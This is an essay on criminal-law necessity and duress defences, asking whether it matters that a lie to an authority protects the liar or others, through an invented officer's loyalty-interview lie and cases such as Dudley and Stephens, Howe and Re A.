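# Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding Necessity in Deceiving Authority to Keep One's Values

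## Necessity, duress and whose danger counts

Necessity and duress are defences to a criminal charge. A person who pleads either admits to breaking a rule but argues that circumstances or someone's threats left no acceptable alternative. English lawyers have argued about these defences since the thirteenth century, mostly in cases of killing, theft and, more recently, driving offences.

People also make these pleas when they have lied to keep their convictions. A believer tells an inquisitor that she accepts the official doctrine. An employee assures his manager that he agrees with a policy he thinks cruel. Each faces an authority, meaning a person or body with a recognised claim to direct or question them, and each expects to lose the conviction if they answer honestly. So they deceive the authority, which means they intentionally cause it to hold a false belief, by a lie, a misleading truth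 or a pretence. Silence and an open refusal to answer are not deception. The deceivers later say that they had to do it. Even if that is true, the deception may have protected the deceiver, other people or both, and criminal lawyers have had to decide with some precision how much the difference matters.

### The officer at the loyalty interview

The following case is invented. An immigration officer decides 200 asylum appeals a year. She thinks that when the evidence is evenly balanced the applicant should get the benefit of the doubt, and her ministry has started to treat that view as disloyal. It questions its officers at loyalty interviews, and it sends those who admit to such convictions on a retraining course that usually changes their minds. At her interview the officer lies and says that she has no such convictions. Suppose that lying there is an offence, so that she needs a defence.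 The case has three versions:

- In version A, the state imprisons officers who admit to such convictions.
- In version B, the penalty is only the course, and the ministry has already moved her to a desk where she decides nothing. Her convictions are all that is at stake.
- In version C, the penalty is again the course, but she still decides appeals.

In versions B and C she is free to resign. This matters because nearly every rule below requires, in some form, that the person had no other way to avert the danger.

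In version B, the woman's convictions are about refugees, but her lie does not protect refugees. It is easy to infer that it does from what her convictions are about, but the fact that she holds a value is separate from the people the value concerns.

### What each plea claims

Necessity is the plea that breaking a rule was the only way to avert a worse harm. Duress is the plea that a grave threat left the person no alternative they could fairly be expected to take. Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2006), in a consultation paper on the two defences, illustrates necessity with someone who breaks into private property to rescue elderly residents from a fire. Its leading example of duress is a case from 1933, in which Peter Whelan took in a box of stolen coins because the man who brought it carried a revolver. The jury found that he had acted under threat of immediate death or serious violence.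 The trial judge thought this only a reason for a lighter sentence, but the appeal court directed an acquittal.

The Commission distinguishes duress from necessity by the source of the danger. A case is one of duress if another person demands the act under threat, and one of necessity if the danger comes from something like a fire or a storm. Other lawyers distinguish the two by what the defendant claims about the act, which is more useful for deciding whose danger counts. A defendant who offers a justification claims that the act was permissible or right in the circumstances. A defendant who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but claims that they should not be blamed or punished for it. Necessity is usually a justification and duress is usually an excuse. Because either one normally leads to acquittal, the Commission thinks the distinction makes little practical difference outside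 murder.

Self-defence is the use of necessary means against an unjust attack. Despite its name, it includes defending a stranger: section 32 of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) covers defensive action against "a present unlawful attack on oneself or another". It is of little use to the officer, because a ministry that questions its own staff is not attacking them, at least in versions B and C.

Horder (1998), in *Self-Defence, Necessity and Duress*, builds on work by Suzanne Uniacke and asks a different question for each plea. For necessity, the question is whether it was morally imperative to act, even if that meant doing some wrong. For duress, it is whether we should expect this person to make the sacrifice that holding out would involve. For self-defence, it is whether the person took necessary and proportionate steps against somebody who unjustly posed a threat. Most of the differences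 between the rules arise because the duress question, unlike the necessity question, is about a particular person and what she would have to sacrifice.

Not everyone accepts the scheme. Tamblyn (2015), in *Necessity and Murder*, lists writers who call duress a justification, writers who place it between justification and excuse, and writers who doubt that those categories are useful. He thinks the classification is too contested to explain why necessity might be a defence to murder when duress is not. He may be right about murder, but on the narrower question of whose danger counts, the scheme fits at least one major statute almost exactly.

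### Whose danger each rule counts

That statute is the German *Criminal Code*, which puts the justification and the excuse in neighbouring sections. Section 34, the justification, applies to a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honour, property "or another legal interest", whether the danger threatens the person who acts or anybody else. But the protected interest must substantially outweigh the one that the act harms, and the act must be an adequate means of averting the danger. Section 35, the excuse, covers only dangers to life, limb or liberty that threaten the person who acts, a relative or a close person. It requires no such weighing, so someone who breaks the law to save her own liberty need not show that her liberty mattered more than whatever she damaged.

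The circle of relatives has odd edges. It takes in fiancés, foster children and the siblings of a spouse, and divorce does not remove anyone from it. So a man who wounds a bystander, because that is the only way to save his former wife's brother from an equally bad wound, can ask for the excuse. If he does the same thing for a stranger, the interests on the two sides are equal, section 34 fails him, and section 35 was never open. (The excuse has a brake of its own. It lapses where one could expect the offender to accept the danger, in particular because she caused it or because a special legal relationship obliges her to bear it. A prosecutor might well try that last point on a public official.)

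In version A the officer faces a loss of liberty, which is on the short list, and she is protecting herself, so she can ask for the excuse without any weighing of interests. In version B nothing on the short list is in danger, so she would need section 34. She would have to persuade a court that her convictions are a "legal interest" and that they substantially outweigh the ministry's interest in an honest answer. In version C she can point to the applicants, but they are neither her relatives nor close to her, so again only section 34 is available.

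American drafters separated the same two ideas but differed on whose danger counts. The American Law Institute, a private law-reform body, wrote its *Model Penal Code* (1985) as a draft for state legislatures to copy from. It adopted the code in 1962 and later reissued it with explanatory notes. Section 3.02, the "choice of evils" justification, covers conduct the actor believes necessary to avoid a harm or evil "to himself or to another", provided that harm is greater than the one the broken law exists to prevent and the legislature has not already settled the conflict. Section 2.09, the duress rule, applies when someone gives in to unlawful force, or a threat of it, aimed at himself or at "the person of another", and a reasonably firm person in the same position would have given in too. In both rules, "another" means anyone. New York's enacted version of the duress rule, in the New York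 State Senate's *Duress*, likewise covers force against the defendant "or a third person" and does not mention family.

The American duress rule still would not help the officer much. A retraining course is not force. The imprisonment in version A is force, but she would struggle to call it unlawful if the law authorising it is valid. The Model Penal Code's choice-of-evils defence would suit her better because it covers any kind of harm, but she would need to find a jurisdiction that has it. According to its foreword, the Code influenced thirty-four new state codes in some part. However, Hoffheimer finds in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, and that the states with one restrict it heavily.

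English judges came to their own circle of protected people by a longer road. Lord Justice Brooke collected the old texts in *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), a case in which a hospital asked the Court of Appeal whether it could lawfully separate twins by an operation that would probably save one and would certainly kill the other. Bracton, in the thirteenth century, would spare a man who killed unavoidably "in order to save himself and his family". In 1887 Sir James Stephen, who had spent years trying to codify the criminal law, stated the principle more generally. His definition has these parts:

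- The person acted only to avoid consequences that he could not otherwise avoid.
- Those consequences would have inflicted "inevitable and irreparable evil" on him or on "others whom he was bound to protect".
- He did no more than was reasonably necessary.
- The evil he inflicted was not disproportionate to the evil he avoided.

Stephen thought the extent of the principle "unascertained", except that it did not cover the shipwrecked sailors of *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), who had killed and eaten a boy. His definition is a hybrid. He uses the word "excused", and the limit on whose danger counts looks like part of an excuse, but the last requirement is close to a lesser-evils test, which compares the harm done with the harm averted, whoever would have suffered it. Brooke relied on Stephen to hold the operation on the twins lawful, and Tamblyn complains, with some justification, that Brooke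 did not restate the test accurately. The restatement that Tamblyn reports still requires the evil to be inevitable and irreparable and the response proportionate, but it omits the words about whom the evil threatens, so danger to anyone can count.

The modern rule on duress is in the House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005). Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. At his trial he admitted that he had forced his way into a house with a knife and tried to empty a safe. He said in his defence that the woman's boyfriend, who had a reputation for violence and had been talking of murders he had just committed, had ambushed him outside his home, told him that he and his family would be harmed if he didn't carry out the burglary, and sent a man with a gun along with him. The judge asked the jury whether threats to Hasan's family had driven him to the burglary,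 whether they would have driven a reasonable person of his age and background to it, whether he could have avoided it without harm to his family, and whether he had voluntarily put himself where he knew such threats were likely. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to nine years. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but the House of Lords restored it.

Lord Bingham used the occasion to restate the limits of duress, and he said that where he had a choice he would rather tighten them than relax them. The threat must be one of death or serious injury. Its target must be the defendant, his immediate family or someone close to him. Lord Bingham also approved a standard direction to juries that adds any person for whose safety the defendant would reasonably regard himself as responsible. (Nobody in *Hasan* disputed this part of the law. As the Law Reform Commission notes, the target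 of the threats was not at issue.)

The officer has a weak defence under the English rule. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018), notes that every authority recognising duress has involved a threat of death or really serious bodily harm, and that a threat of serious psychological injury is not enough. That rules out version B. Version A is doubtful, since only scattered judicial remarks support counting a threat of imprisonment. Version C has some merit, because an officer with an applicant's appeal on her desk might reasonably regard herself as responsible for that applicant's safety, and some applicants do risk death if they lose. She would still have to show that the danger was imminent and that her lie was a reasonable response to it.

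Australia's federal code is more favourable to the officer in version B because, according to the Attorney-General's Department, it does not restrict the kind of harm that a threat must involve. She could therefore at least begin to plead duress. She would then have to show that there was no reasonable way to make the threat ineffective, and the prosecutor would ask why she did not resign.

Law reformers have mostly wanted duress to cover threats against anyone, whatever their relationship to the defendant. Canada's reform commission proposed in 1982 to limit the defence to threats against people under the defendant's protection, but by 1986 it wanted the rule to cover anyone. England's Law Commission recommended the same in 1993. Australian common law already requires only that the threat concern "a human being". Ireland's Law Reform Commission, which surveys these positions, provisionally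 agreed. It argued by analogy with self-defence, which requires no special relationship, and added that a threat to a close friend can be as compelling as a threat to a relative.

Even so, a limit on whose danger counts tends to return. The same paper concedes that a defendant who gave in to a threat against a stranger will find it harder to show that nobody could reasonably have expected him to bear it. Similarly, under the American test of reasonable firmness, a juror who would burgle a house to save her daughter may not believe that a reasonably firm person would do it for a stranger.

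So the law gives altruists no general advantage. When the plea is a justification, the law treats an officer who saves an applicant the same as one who saves herself. When the plea is an excuse, someone who saves a stranger is at a disadvantage. In Germany, a woman who cannot show that she averted a substantially greater harm may still rely on section 35 if she saved herself or her sister from prison or injury, but she has no fallback if she saved a stranger. In the United States and Ireland, the fallback is formally available to someone who saved a stranger, but it is harder to use in that case.

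### Frailty, close ties and the choice between evils

Many readers will find this backwards, because selfless lawbreaking seems easier to forgive. The case for the law's arrangement starts from what we can reasonably ask of frightened people.

Hobbes, whom Brooke quotes in *Re A (Conjoined Twins)*, gave the most uncompromising version: "no law can oblige a man to abandon his own preservation." He reasoned that a man threatened with immediate death expects to die now if he obeys the law and later, on the gallows, if he breaks it. Breaking it gains him time, so the law's threat cannot deter him. English courts have rejected some of Hobbes's conclusions, such as the starving man's right to steal food. The argument also proves little about lesser dangers, since the prospect of prison for lying could well outweigh that of a retraining course.

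Modern writers put the point in terms of fairness. The official commentary on the *Model Penal Code* calls the law "hypocritical" if it holds defendants to a standard that judges are not prepared to say they could and should meet themselves. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231*, on the state's duress rule, says the penal law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. The judge in *Hasan* told the jury that they were "not expected to imagine a saint". The Irish paper quotes a description of this kind of excuse as "compassion for one of our kind caught in a maelstrom of circumstances".

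Frailty explains why the defence covers family as well as the defendant, since many people would resist a threat to their own lives but give way at once if the threat were to their child. It does not explain Stephen's phrase "bound to protect", which is about duty rather than affection. A parent has both, but a lifeguard has a duty to swimmers she has never met, and a man may love a friend whom he has no duty to protect. German law follows attachment, covering relatives and close persons. English law has moved towards responsibility, and the Court of Appeal went furthest in *Shayler, R v* (2001), when it added people for whom "the situation makes him responsible", such as strangers who will die in an explosion unless the defendant obeys the bomber. Danger to the applicants in version C might therefore count in English law, but not in German law.

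Necessity can justify conduct, and later lawyers quote Brooke's account of how it differs from duress. In a case of pure necessity, he wrote, external pressure has not irresistibly overborne the actor's mind. She claims that she was right to avoid the greater of two evils. Brooke was following England's Law Commission, which had noted in 1993 that such a decision may come from careful judgment. The Commission also noted that the decision requires a comparison of harms, because no court could call conduct justified if the harm it avoided were the smaller one. According to a textbook the Court of Appeal quotes, it is quite inappropriate to speak of a surgeon's will as overborne when she decides that a patient who cannot consent needs an operation. She has made a reasoned decision, and others can check her reasoning without asking whether she is related to the patient.

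This contrast needs two qualifications. Lord Woolf, giving the judgment in *Shayler*, said that the courts have largely ignored or blurred the distinction between necessity and duress of circumstances (the modern English name for duress that comes from a situation rather than a threat), and he thought they were right to do so. Also, people under duress are not literally "overborne", because their conduct results from a conscious decision, according to the Hawaii commentary. Hasan presumably knew what he was doing when he went for the safe. He differs from the surgeon because he asks for acquittal on the ground that nobody could fairly have expected him to act otherwise, whereas her ground is that nobody should have wanted her to.

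Tamblyn offers a different account of why killing under duress seems worse than killing from necessity. Someone who gives in to a threat passes his own danger on to an innocent person, which may be why one senior judge called such a killer cowardly. The account has some force when applied to killing, but it is less persuasive when applied to the officer, whose lie in version A sends no one else to the prison cell she avoids. If her lie wrongs anyone, it wrongs the ministry, which was entitled to ask for a true answer and didn't get one.

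The officer's manner also matters here. She probably prepared for her interview and may have rehearsed. In version A, she can still argue that hardly anyone would volunteer for prison, even if she was calm. In version C, she is much more like the surgeon, and her plea has to rely on the comparison of evils.

### Three senses of "self-regarding"

Necessity is self-regarding when the harm averted would have fallen on the person who acts, and other-regarding when it would have fallen on someone else. By that test, versions A and B are self-regarding. Version C is mixed, because the officer stands to lose her convictions and the applicants stand to lose a sympathetic judge. People also call a plea self-regarding for two other reasons, and failing to distinguish the three causes a good deal of confusion.

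One difference between duress and necessity is whose reason the person acts on. Horder describes some reasons as agent-specific: they are reasons for me to do something without automatically being reasons for other people to do it. Hasan had a reason of this kind. The harm was partly other-regarding, since his family was in danger as well as himself, but he gave in because they were *his* family, and a passer-by would not have had that reason. Horder extends the idea to groups. If a madman threatens to kill a random member of a group unless one of them pulls a stranger's hair, and one of them does, Horder counts that as duress and not necessity, because the value at stake belongs to the group.

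A reason can also be mine without being only mine. Horder notes that objective values may be my values too, but are then not solely mine. In version C the officer's reason might be that people who fear persecution should get a fair decision. Any colleague could share it, and would have as much reason to cover for her as she has to lie. In version B her reason might be "these are my convictions and I want to keep them", which is as agent-specific as a reason can be. It could also be that the convictions are true, and that it is a good thing for somebody in the ministry to hold them. That reason is open to everyone, even though the only loss in sight is her own. (That she alone can answer the interviewer's question shows nothing either way. It settles who has to tell the lie, and leaves open why.)

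The remaining sense concerns who judges the need. A judge in one's own cause is someone who decides a question from which they stand to gain, and lawyers have distrusted such judges for as long as they have written about necessity. In 1846 royal commissioners drafting a criminal code for England left out any defence for people who kill an innocent person to save their own lives. They explained that they would sooner leave such people to the mercy of the Crown than protect the general tendency "to overrate the danger to which they are exposed" and to undervalue someone else's life. Stephen wrote in 1883 that there was no fear of people being too ready to obey the ordinary law, but great fear of their being too ready to find exceptions that suited their own case. He wanted a jury to decide afterwards, because jurors are not under the pressure that moved the defendant.

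Under the American choice-of-evils rule, the actor's belief that her conduct was necessary is enough to raise the defence, though if she formed it recklessly or negligently she can still be guilty of offences for which recklessness or negligence suffices. The textbook *Understanding Criminal Law*, on the *Model Penal Code* (2022), explains that the judge or jury, not the actor, decides which evil was greater. So the officer can keep her defence even if she was wrong that the course would have changed her mind, but her opinion that fair appeals matter more than honest interviews carries no special weight. English prosecutors, following *Hasan*, expect a defendant's belief in the threat to be reasonable as well as genuine. In Germany, a person who wrongly believes in circumstances that would excuse her under section 35 escapes punishment if the mistake was unavoidable, and otherwise gets a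 reduced penalty.

This sense is independent of the other two. In version C, the harm would fall partly on the applicants, and the reason may be one that anybody could share, but the officer herself still decides whether the lie is necessary, and she keeps her convictions and her post if she decides that it is. The doctors in *Re A* had a stronger position because the hospital put its reasoning to a court before anyone operated. The officer cannot put hers to the ministry, since asking whether she may lie about her convictions would reveal them. She could talk to a lawyer or a friend, but neither has the authority to decide for her.

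## Why Dudley and Stephens could not plead necessity

The best-known objection to letting people judge their own need comes from a case of cannibalism. On 5 July 1884 a storm wrecked an English yacht about 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. The crew of four escaped in an open boat: Thomas Dudley, the captain; Edwin Stephens; a seaman named Brooks; and Richard Parker, a boy of seventeen. The jury's findings, printed in the Queen's Bench Division's *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, describe what followed almost day by day.

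The four had no water and only two one-pound tins of turnips to eat. On the fourth day they caught a small turtle, which lasted them until the twelfth. For the next eight days they ate nothing, and they drank only what rain they could catch in their oilskin capes. On the eighteenth day Dudley and Stephens suggested to Brooks that they sacrifice someone to save the rest. They evidently meant the boy, Parker, whom nobody consulted. Brooks objected. On 24 July Dudley proposed drawing lots, but Brooks refused, and again nobody asked Parker. Dudley and Stephens talked about their families and said it would be better to kill the boy. By the next morning no ship had appeared. Parker was lying in the bottom of the boat, too weak from hunger and drinking seawater to resist. Dudley told Brooks to have a sleep, said a prayer asking forgiveness, told Parker that his time had come, and put a knife into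 his throat. All three men, including Brooks, fed on the body for four days, until a passing ship picked them up.

The jurors at Exeter found the facts and left five judges in London to decide whether the killing was murder. They found, in the defendants' favour, that the men would probably have died before the rescue if they had not eaten Parker, and that Parker would probably have died before any of them. But they also found that if there was any need to kill somebody, there was no more need to kill the boy than one of the men, and this defeated the plea of necessity. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, gave the court's judgment in December. The court found Dudley and Stephens guilty of murder and sentenced them to death, and the Crown then commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

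### A fourth man who will not eat

Dudley and Stephens killed a boy to save themselves, but most of Coleridge's reasons for rejecting their plea of necessity have nothing to do with who benefited. Suppose, for example, that Brooks's place in the boat is taken by a man who will not eat human flesh whatever happens. He expects to starve, and he has no friend or relative on board. He kills Parker so that Dudley and Stephens can eat and live, which makes his necessity entirely other-regarding.

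Coleridge's longest argument is that Parker threatened no one. Defence counsel had said that the old definitions of murder left room for killing an innocent person to save one's own life. The Queen's Bench Division's full judgment in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* goes through those definitions writer by writer, and Coleridge concludes that when the old writers called a private killing necessary, they meant self-defence. Matthew Hale, the seventeenth-century judge he trusted most, considered a man whose attacker will kill him unless he kills an innocent bystander. Hale thought the man may kill the attacker but "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent". Hale also denied that a starving man may steal food, and Coleridge asks what he would have said about a starving man who kills.

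The only real authority for the necessity defence was Francis Bacon, who wrote that a drowning man may push another off a plank. Coleridge observed that Bacon cited nobody for this. He conceded that Bacon might be right in "many conceivable states of things", but would not accept a general licence to kill an "innocent and unoffending neighbour".

All of this applies equally to the fourth man. Parker is no more of a danger to Dudley and Stephens when someone else holds the knife. Hale does speak of dying *oneself*, but his reason is the bystander's innocence, and the bystander is just as innocent when the killer acts for somebody else.

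Coleridge also denied that people have an absolute duty to preserve their own lives. Preserving one's life is generally a duty, he said, but "it may be the plainest and the highest duty to sacrifice it." He said a captain owes that sacrifice to his crew, a crew to its passengers, and soldiers to women and children, as on the *Birkenhead*, a troopship whose soldiers stood on deck while the women and children took the boats. On this view, Dudley, as captain, owed that sacrifice to Parker, who was one of his crew.

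This argument is incomplete. It shows that people must sometimes give up their lives, but not that the men in this boat had to. The *Birkenhead* is also an odd comparison, because a soldier who kept a place in a boat for himself would not have cut anyone's throat. The argument therefore depends on Parker's innocence. It can be extended to the fourth man, although he is ready to die and makes no claim for his own survival. If Dudley had a duty to die rather than kill the boy, he had no right to be saved by the boy's killing, so the fourth man cannot say that he was securing something to which Dudley was entitled. Put this way, the argument concerns what anyone may do to keep a person alive, so it covers both boats.

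The defence also raises the problem of how to compare the value of lives. Coleridge asked whether the measure should be "strength, or intellect, or what?", and noted that the men had picked the weakest and youngest. Drawing lots would have avoided any ranking, but an unwilling loser would still have been an innocent person whom somebody killed. Coleridge was unenthusiastic about lots too. In an American case of 1842, sailors had thrown passengers overboard from an overloaded boat. He thought the court was right to condemn them but found it "somewhat strange" that it wanted a ballot.

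The obvious reply is that all four would probably have died if nobody had killed Parker. Andrew Ashworth, a criminal lawyer whom the Court of Appeal quotes at length in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), sees a strong social interest in saving the larger number, although he would want a fair procedure, such as drawing lots, for choosing the victim. Horder, in *Self-Defence, Necessity and Duress*, distinguishes promoting innocent life, which means saving as many people as possible, from honouring it, which may mean refusing to kill an innocent person even if more people die as a result. Coleridge took the second view.

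The fourth man has a weaker case on this point than Dudley had. He has to explain both why he killed Parker rather than Dudley or Stephens and why he did not offer himself. He expected to starve and had no use for the food, and his own body would have kept three people alive instead of two.

The remaining argument depends on self-regard. Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" and said the defendants' principle "leaves to him who is to profit by it" the decision that killing is necessary. Nobody disputed Dudley's hunger, but someone had to estimate how likely a ship was, how long Parker would last, and whether they could wait another day, and the people making the estimate would live longer if they decided to kill. Coleridge remarked that a ship might have come the next day, making the killing unnecessary, or never, making it useless. The men's talk of their families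 did not solve this problem. Wanting to get home to one's children is generous in a way, but it gives a man another reason to conclude that the boy must die.

The fourth man escapes this objection because he gains nothing, but part of Coleridge's question still applies to him. Two old legal rules of fair procedure are that no one should judge their own cause and that a judge must hear the other side. The fourth man keeps the first rule but breaks the second, because he decides on his own authority that Parker will die and never asks Parker. That objection applies to any private person who makes such a decision, whatever his motives. On Coleridge's reasoning the fourth man is a murderer, so self-interest cannot be what made Dudley and Stephens murderers, though it was a further reason to distrust their account of what was necessary.

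### Threats instead of hunger

Coleridge admitted that the temptation had been terrible. "We are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves," he wrote. The *Model Penal Code* would later call this hypocritical, describing it in almost the same words. A century after the case of the yacht *Mignonette*, the House of Lords had to decide whether to hold people to the same standard when the pressure came from another person.

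According to *R v Howe & Bannister*, a summary for law students, a thirty-five-year-old man named Murray drove three younger men to a public lavatory, where a seventeen-year-old was tortured. Howe, nineteen, and Bannister, twenty, joined in the kicking and punching, having heard that they would be treated similarly if they disobeyed Murray. Another of the group strangled the victim. The next night, Howe and Bannister strangled a nineteen-year-old man there on Murray's orders. They pleaded duress.

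The House of Lords' *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987) closed the defence of duress to anyone charged with murder, including someone who only assisted the killer. Lord Hailsham applied *Dudley and Stephens* to duress as well as necessity. He thought the distinction was irrelevant here because he could not see how a person of ordinary fortitude could be excused for giving in to one kind of pressure but not the other.

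Most of the judges' reasons would also justify convicting the fourth man. Hailsham pointed out that the victim's life is worth no less than the killer's, or than the life of someone the killer loves. Lord Mackay asked whether the law should ever give an individual the right to choose "that one innocent person should be killed rather than another". Neither argument depends on the killer saving himself. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Ward did describe the policy of *Howe* in terms of self-interest, as a refusal to let a person be "judge in his own cause" of the value of his life over someone else's, but he immediately extended this to the life of a loved one. On that view, a mother who kills a stranger to save her daughter is as partial a judge as Dudley was.

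*Howe* has many critics. England's Law Commission replied in 1993 that using the criminal law to demand heroism is pointless and wrong, and that a person may kill under duress to save third parties as well as herself. The Law Reform Commission of Ireland, which reports this reply, also describes the South African case of *S v Goliath*. A man had stabbed someone who had no money to give him, and his companion had tied the victim's arms. The companion said that the man would have stabbed him to death if he had refused. The trial court acquitted the companion of murder. On appeal, Judge Rumpff held that duress can be a complete defence to murder if no reasonable person in the defendant's position could have been expected to resist. He wrote that only heroes offer up their lives for another, and that for the ordinary person "his life is more valuable than that of another".

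Coleridge saw this human preference as a reason to doubt the defendant's judgment, while Rumpff saw it as a reason not to blame him. Both can be right, because a starving man may be a bad judge of whether he needs to kill, and it may also be unfair to punish him as a murderer for getting it wrong.

None of this helps the fourth man, because nobody threatened him and sitting still would not have required heroism. His best hope is an argument that the Irish commission raised but did not adopt. The commission was inclined to treat duress as a partial excuse that reduces murder to manslaughter, but it accepted that one could coherently argue for a full acquittal where a killer brings about a net saving of life, on the ground that he did the right thing. He could at least make that argument, although a prosecutor would again reply that he might have saved three.

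### The surgeons in *Re A*

The surgeons who wanted to separate the conjoined twins are English law's closest equivalent to the fourth man. Their own lives were not at stake. They proposed an operation that would kill Mary within minutes and save her sister Jodie. Mary's heart and lungs could not sustain her, and she lived on blood that Jodie's heart pumped for both of them. Without the operation, doctors expected the strain to kill both girls within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer. The parents, who were devout Roman Catholics, could not agree to kill one daughter even to save the other. In September 2000 three judges allowed the operation.

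The three Court of Appeal judges made surprisingly little of the fact that the surgeons had nothing to gain, and justified the operation mostly on other grounds. Lord Justice Robert Walker did note that the doctors faced no threat to themselves, but he was explaining why the phrase "duress of circumstances" suited them less well than it suited some hijackers in an earlier case.

Ward relied first on the conflict between the surgeons' legal duty to Mary not to kill her and their legal duty to Jodie to operate. He said the law cannot tell people "Heads I win, tails you lose", so it had to let the surgeons choose the lesser evil. He also thought that Mary was killing Jodie, "as surely as a slow drip of poison", although she was doing nothing unlawful. He compared her to a six-year-old who starts shooting people in a school playground. The child is too young to commit a crime, but others may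 still kill him to protect his victims. Ward called this quasi-self-defence and avoided calling Mary an aggressor.

Lord Justice Brooke concentrated on the problem of choosing a victim, which he thought did not arise with the twins because Mary was "self-designated for a very early death". He took the idea partly from a lecture by John Smith, a professor of criminal law, about the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987. An army corporal told the inquest that he and dozens of others were in the water at the foot of a rope ladder, in danger of drowning. A young man on the ladder was petrified by cold or fear and could not move up or down. After at least ten minutes, the corporal ordered people to push him off. Nobody saw him again, and the corporal and many others climbed to safety. Smith thought a judge could easily distinguish this from *Dudley and Stephens*, because the man had in effect selected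 himself by stopping on the ladder and was blocking a way out that the others had a right to use.

The corporal matters because, unlike the surgeons, he was saving his own life. Setting the cases side by side shows how little the killer's gain has to do with the outcome:

| Case | Did the killer stand to gain? | Was the victim a danger to the people saved? | Did the killer have to pick a victim? | Outcome |
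|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dudley and Stephens | Yes | No | Yes | Murder |
| The fourth man | No | No | Yes | Murder, on Coleridge's reasoning |
| The corporal at Zeebrugge | Yes | Yes, by blocking the ladder | No | No trial; Smith thought him distinguishable from Dudley |
| The surgeons in *Re A* | No | Yes | No | Lawful |

The table proves nothing, since two of these people never stood trial and one of them is imaginary. But it gives little reason to think that the surgeons succeeded because they had no personal stake.

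A ship could have saved Parker, so he was not doomed in the way Mary was, even though the jury found that he would probably have died first. Ward confined the decision to a case where one person cannot live independently "under any circumstances", even with every kind of medical help, and where her continued existence will soon kill the other. Rabbis reasoned similarly when they advised the parents of another pair of conjoined twins, in Philadelphia in 1977. They imagined a man whose parachute has failed grabbing the legs of a second parachutist as he falls past. If one parachute cannot carry both, the rabbis said, the second man may kick the first away, because the first was already "designated for death". Here too the killer is saving himself, and the rabbis did not hold that against him.

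Brooke answered Stephen's fear of self-serving exceptions by noting that doctors in such a case will nearly always have time to put the facts before a court. Court review removes much of Coleridge's worry that the person judging the necessity might benefit from it, and it would have done so equally well if the surgeons had been related to Jodie.

### Whether people may do more for themselves

So far self-regard has been at best irrelevant to whether a killing is justified. Some philosophers think that it can count in the killer's favour, because people may do things to save their own lives that a bystander may not do for them. If so, Dudley could justify some killings that the fourth man could not.

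In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant considers a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. Like Hobbes, Kant argues that the threat of a later execution cannot deter someone who is about to die now. Hobbes excused such a man totally, but Kant concludes only that punishing him is pointless, and holds that the act is still wrong. In an essay four years earlier, Kant had explained that the duty to preserve one's own life is conditional, binding a person only if she can do so without committing a crime, while the duty not to kill someone who is doing her no harm is unconditional. Coleridge could have agreed with this. Kant's argument against punishment depends on the drowning man's fear of immediate death, so it does not cover a spectator on the shore who shoots the man on the plank to make room for a friend. The state can sensibly punish that spectator,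 even though he kills for someone else's sake.

(A small change to the plank matters a good deal. Horder imagines two swimmers who reach it at the same moment and struggle until one of them weakens and drowns. He thinks that each had an equal moral right to try for it. Once one of them is safely aboard, however, the other becomes an unjust threat if he tries to pull him off.)

The Talmud has a case closer to *Howe*. A man tells Rava, a rabbi in fourth-century Babylonia, that the governor of his town has ordered him to kill someone or be killed. Rava tells him to let himself be killed. Who says that your blood is redder, he asks; perhaps the other man's is. His reasoning is that nobody can rank the two lives. This applies equally to a person acting for somebody else, since the fourth man doesn't know whether Dudley's blood is redder than Parker's.

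That does not mean that the rabbis thought people had to be neutral about their own survival. In another passage two travellers are crossing a desert and one of them has only enough water to get one person to a town. Rabbi Akiva rules that the owner may drink it, because his own life comes first. He may keep what will save him, even though his companion will die, but Rava's visitor may not kill. (Shi'i jurists who let believers hide their faith under threat draw a similar line where blood is at stake.)

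Judith Jarvis Thomson considers a harder kind of case in "Self-Defense" (1991). A villain pushes a fat man off a cliff while you are lying on your deck below. He will land on you and crush you, though he will survive. You can save yourself only by shifting your awning so that he bounces off it to his death. He is as innocent as Parker, but unlike Parker he is about to kill you. Thomson thinks you may shift the awning because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, and so he has no right that you not kill him. It follows that a neighbour may shift the awning for you, because the permission depends on a fact about the falling man and not on whose life is at stake. Thomson does not allow you to kill a bystander to save yourself, for instance by using one as a shield.

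Critics found it strange that a man falling through the air, with no control over his movement, could be violating anyone's rights. Jonathan Quong's "Killing in Self-Defense" (2009) argues that you may kill him to save yourself even if he isn't. The falling man keeps his rights, but each of us may give our own life enough special weight to make killing him permissible. A parent might have something like this personal permission on behalf of a child, but a passing stranger has no such reason to prefer you to the falling man. Quong adds that you may not save yourself by using another person's body or belongings, so the permission doesn't allow you to kill just anybody. This limit excludes Dudley and Stephens, who needed Parker's body for food.

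Helen Frowe rejects the personal permission in *Defensive Killing* (2014). The basic problem is that preferring yourself seems to justify much less than Quong needs. It explains why Akiva's traveller may drink his own water and why nobody has to die for a stranger. But killing the stranger is different, because my life being mine does not obviously give me any more claim to his. Quong's defenders can answer that most people feel a difference between the person on the deck and the neighbour who intervenes. That may be so, but the feeling could easily be about blame. We would find it very hard to condemn someone who moved the awning in terror, and we would expect the neighbour to think for longer. Excusing the person on the deck would explain that without any special permission to kill.

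The dispute matters for Jodie and Mary but not for Dudley, whom none of these writers would let off. If Thomson is right, the surgeons could do for Jodie whatever she could have done for herself, which is close to what Ward said about the playground. If the permission is personal, the surgeons would need some tie to Jodie that they did not have to Mary, but both girls were their patients.

### From killing to lying

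The officer who lies at her loyalty interview kills nobody, so much of *Dudley and Stephens* does not apply to her. English courts allow duress, whether by threats or by circumstances, as a defence to every crime except murder, attempted murder and some forms of treason. They have been willing to consider it for men who hijacked an airliner because they feared deportation to Iraq, where they expected torture and execution. They have also considered it for people acting for someone else's sake, such as a defendant who drove while disqualified because, he said, his wife was threatening suicide unless he got his stepson to work. The Court of Appeal recalls that earlier judges, however sceptical of his story, wanted a jury to hear it.

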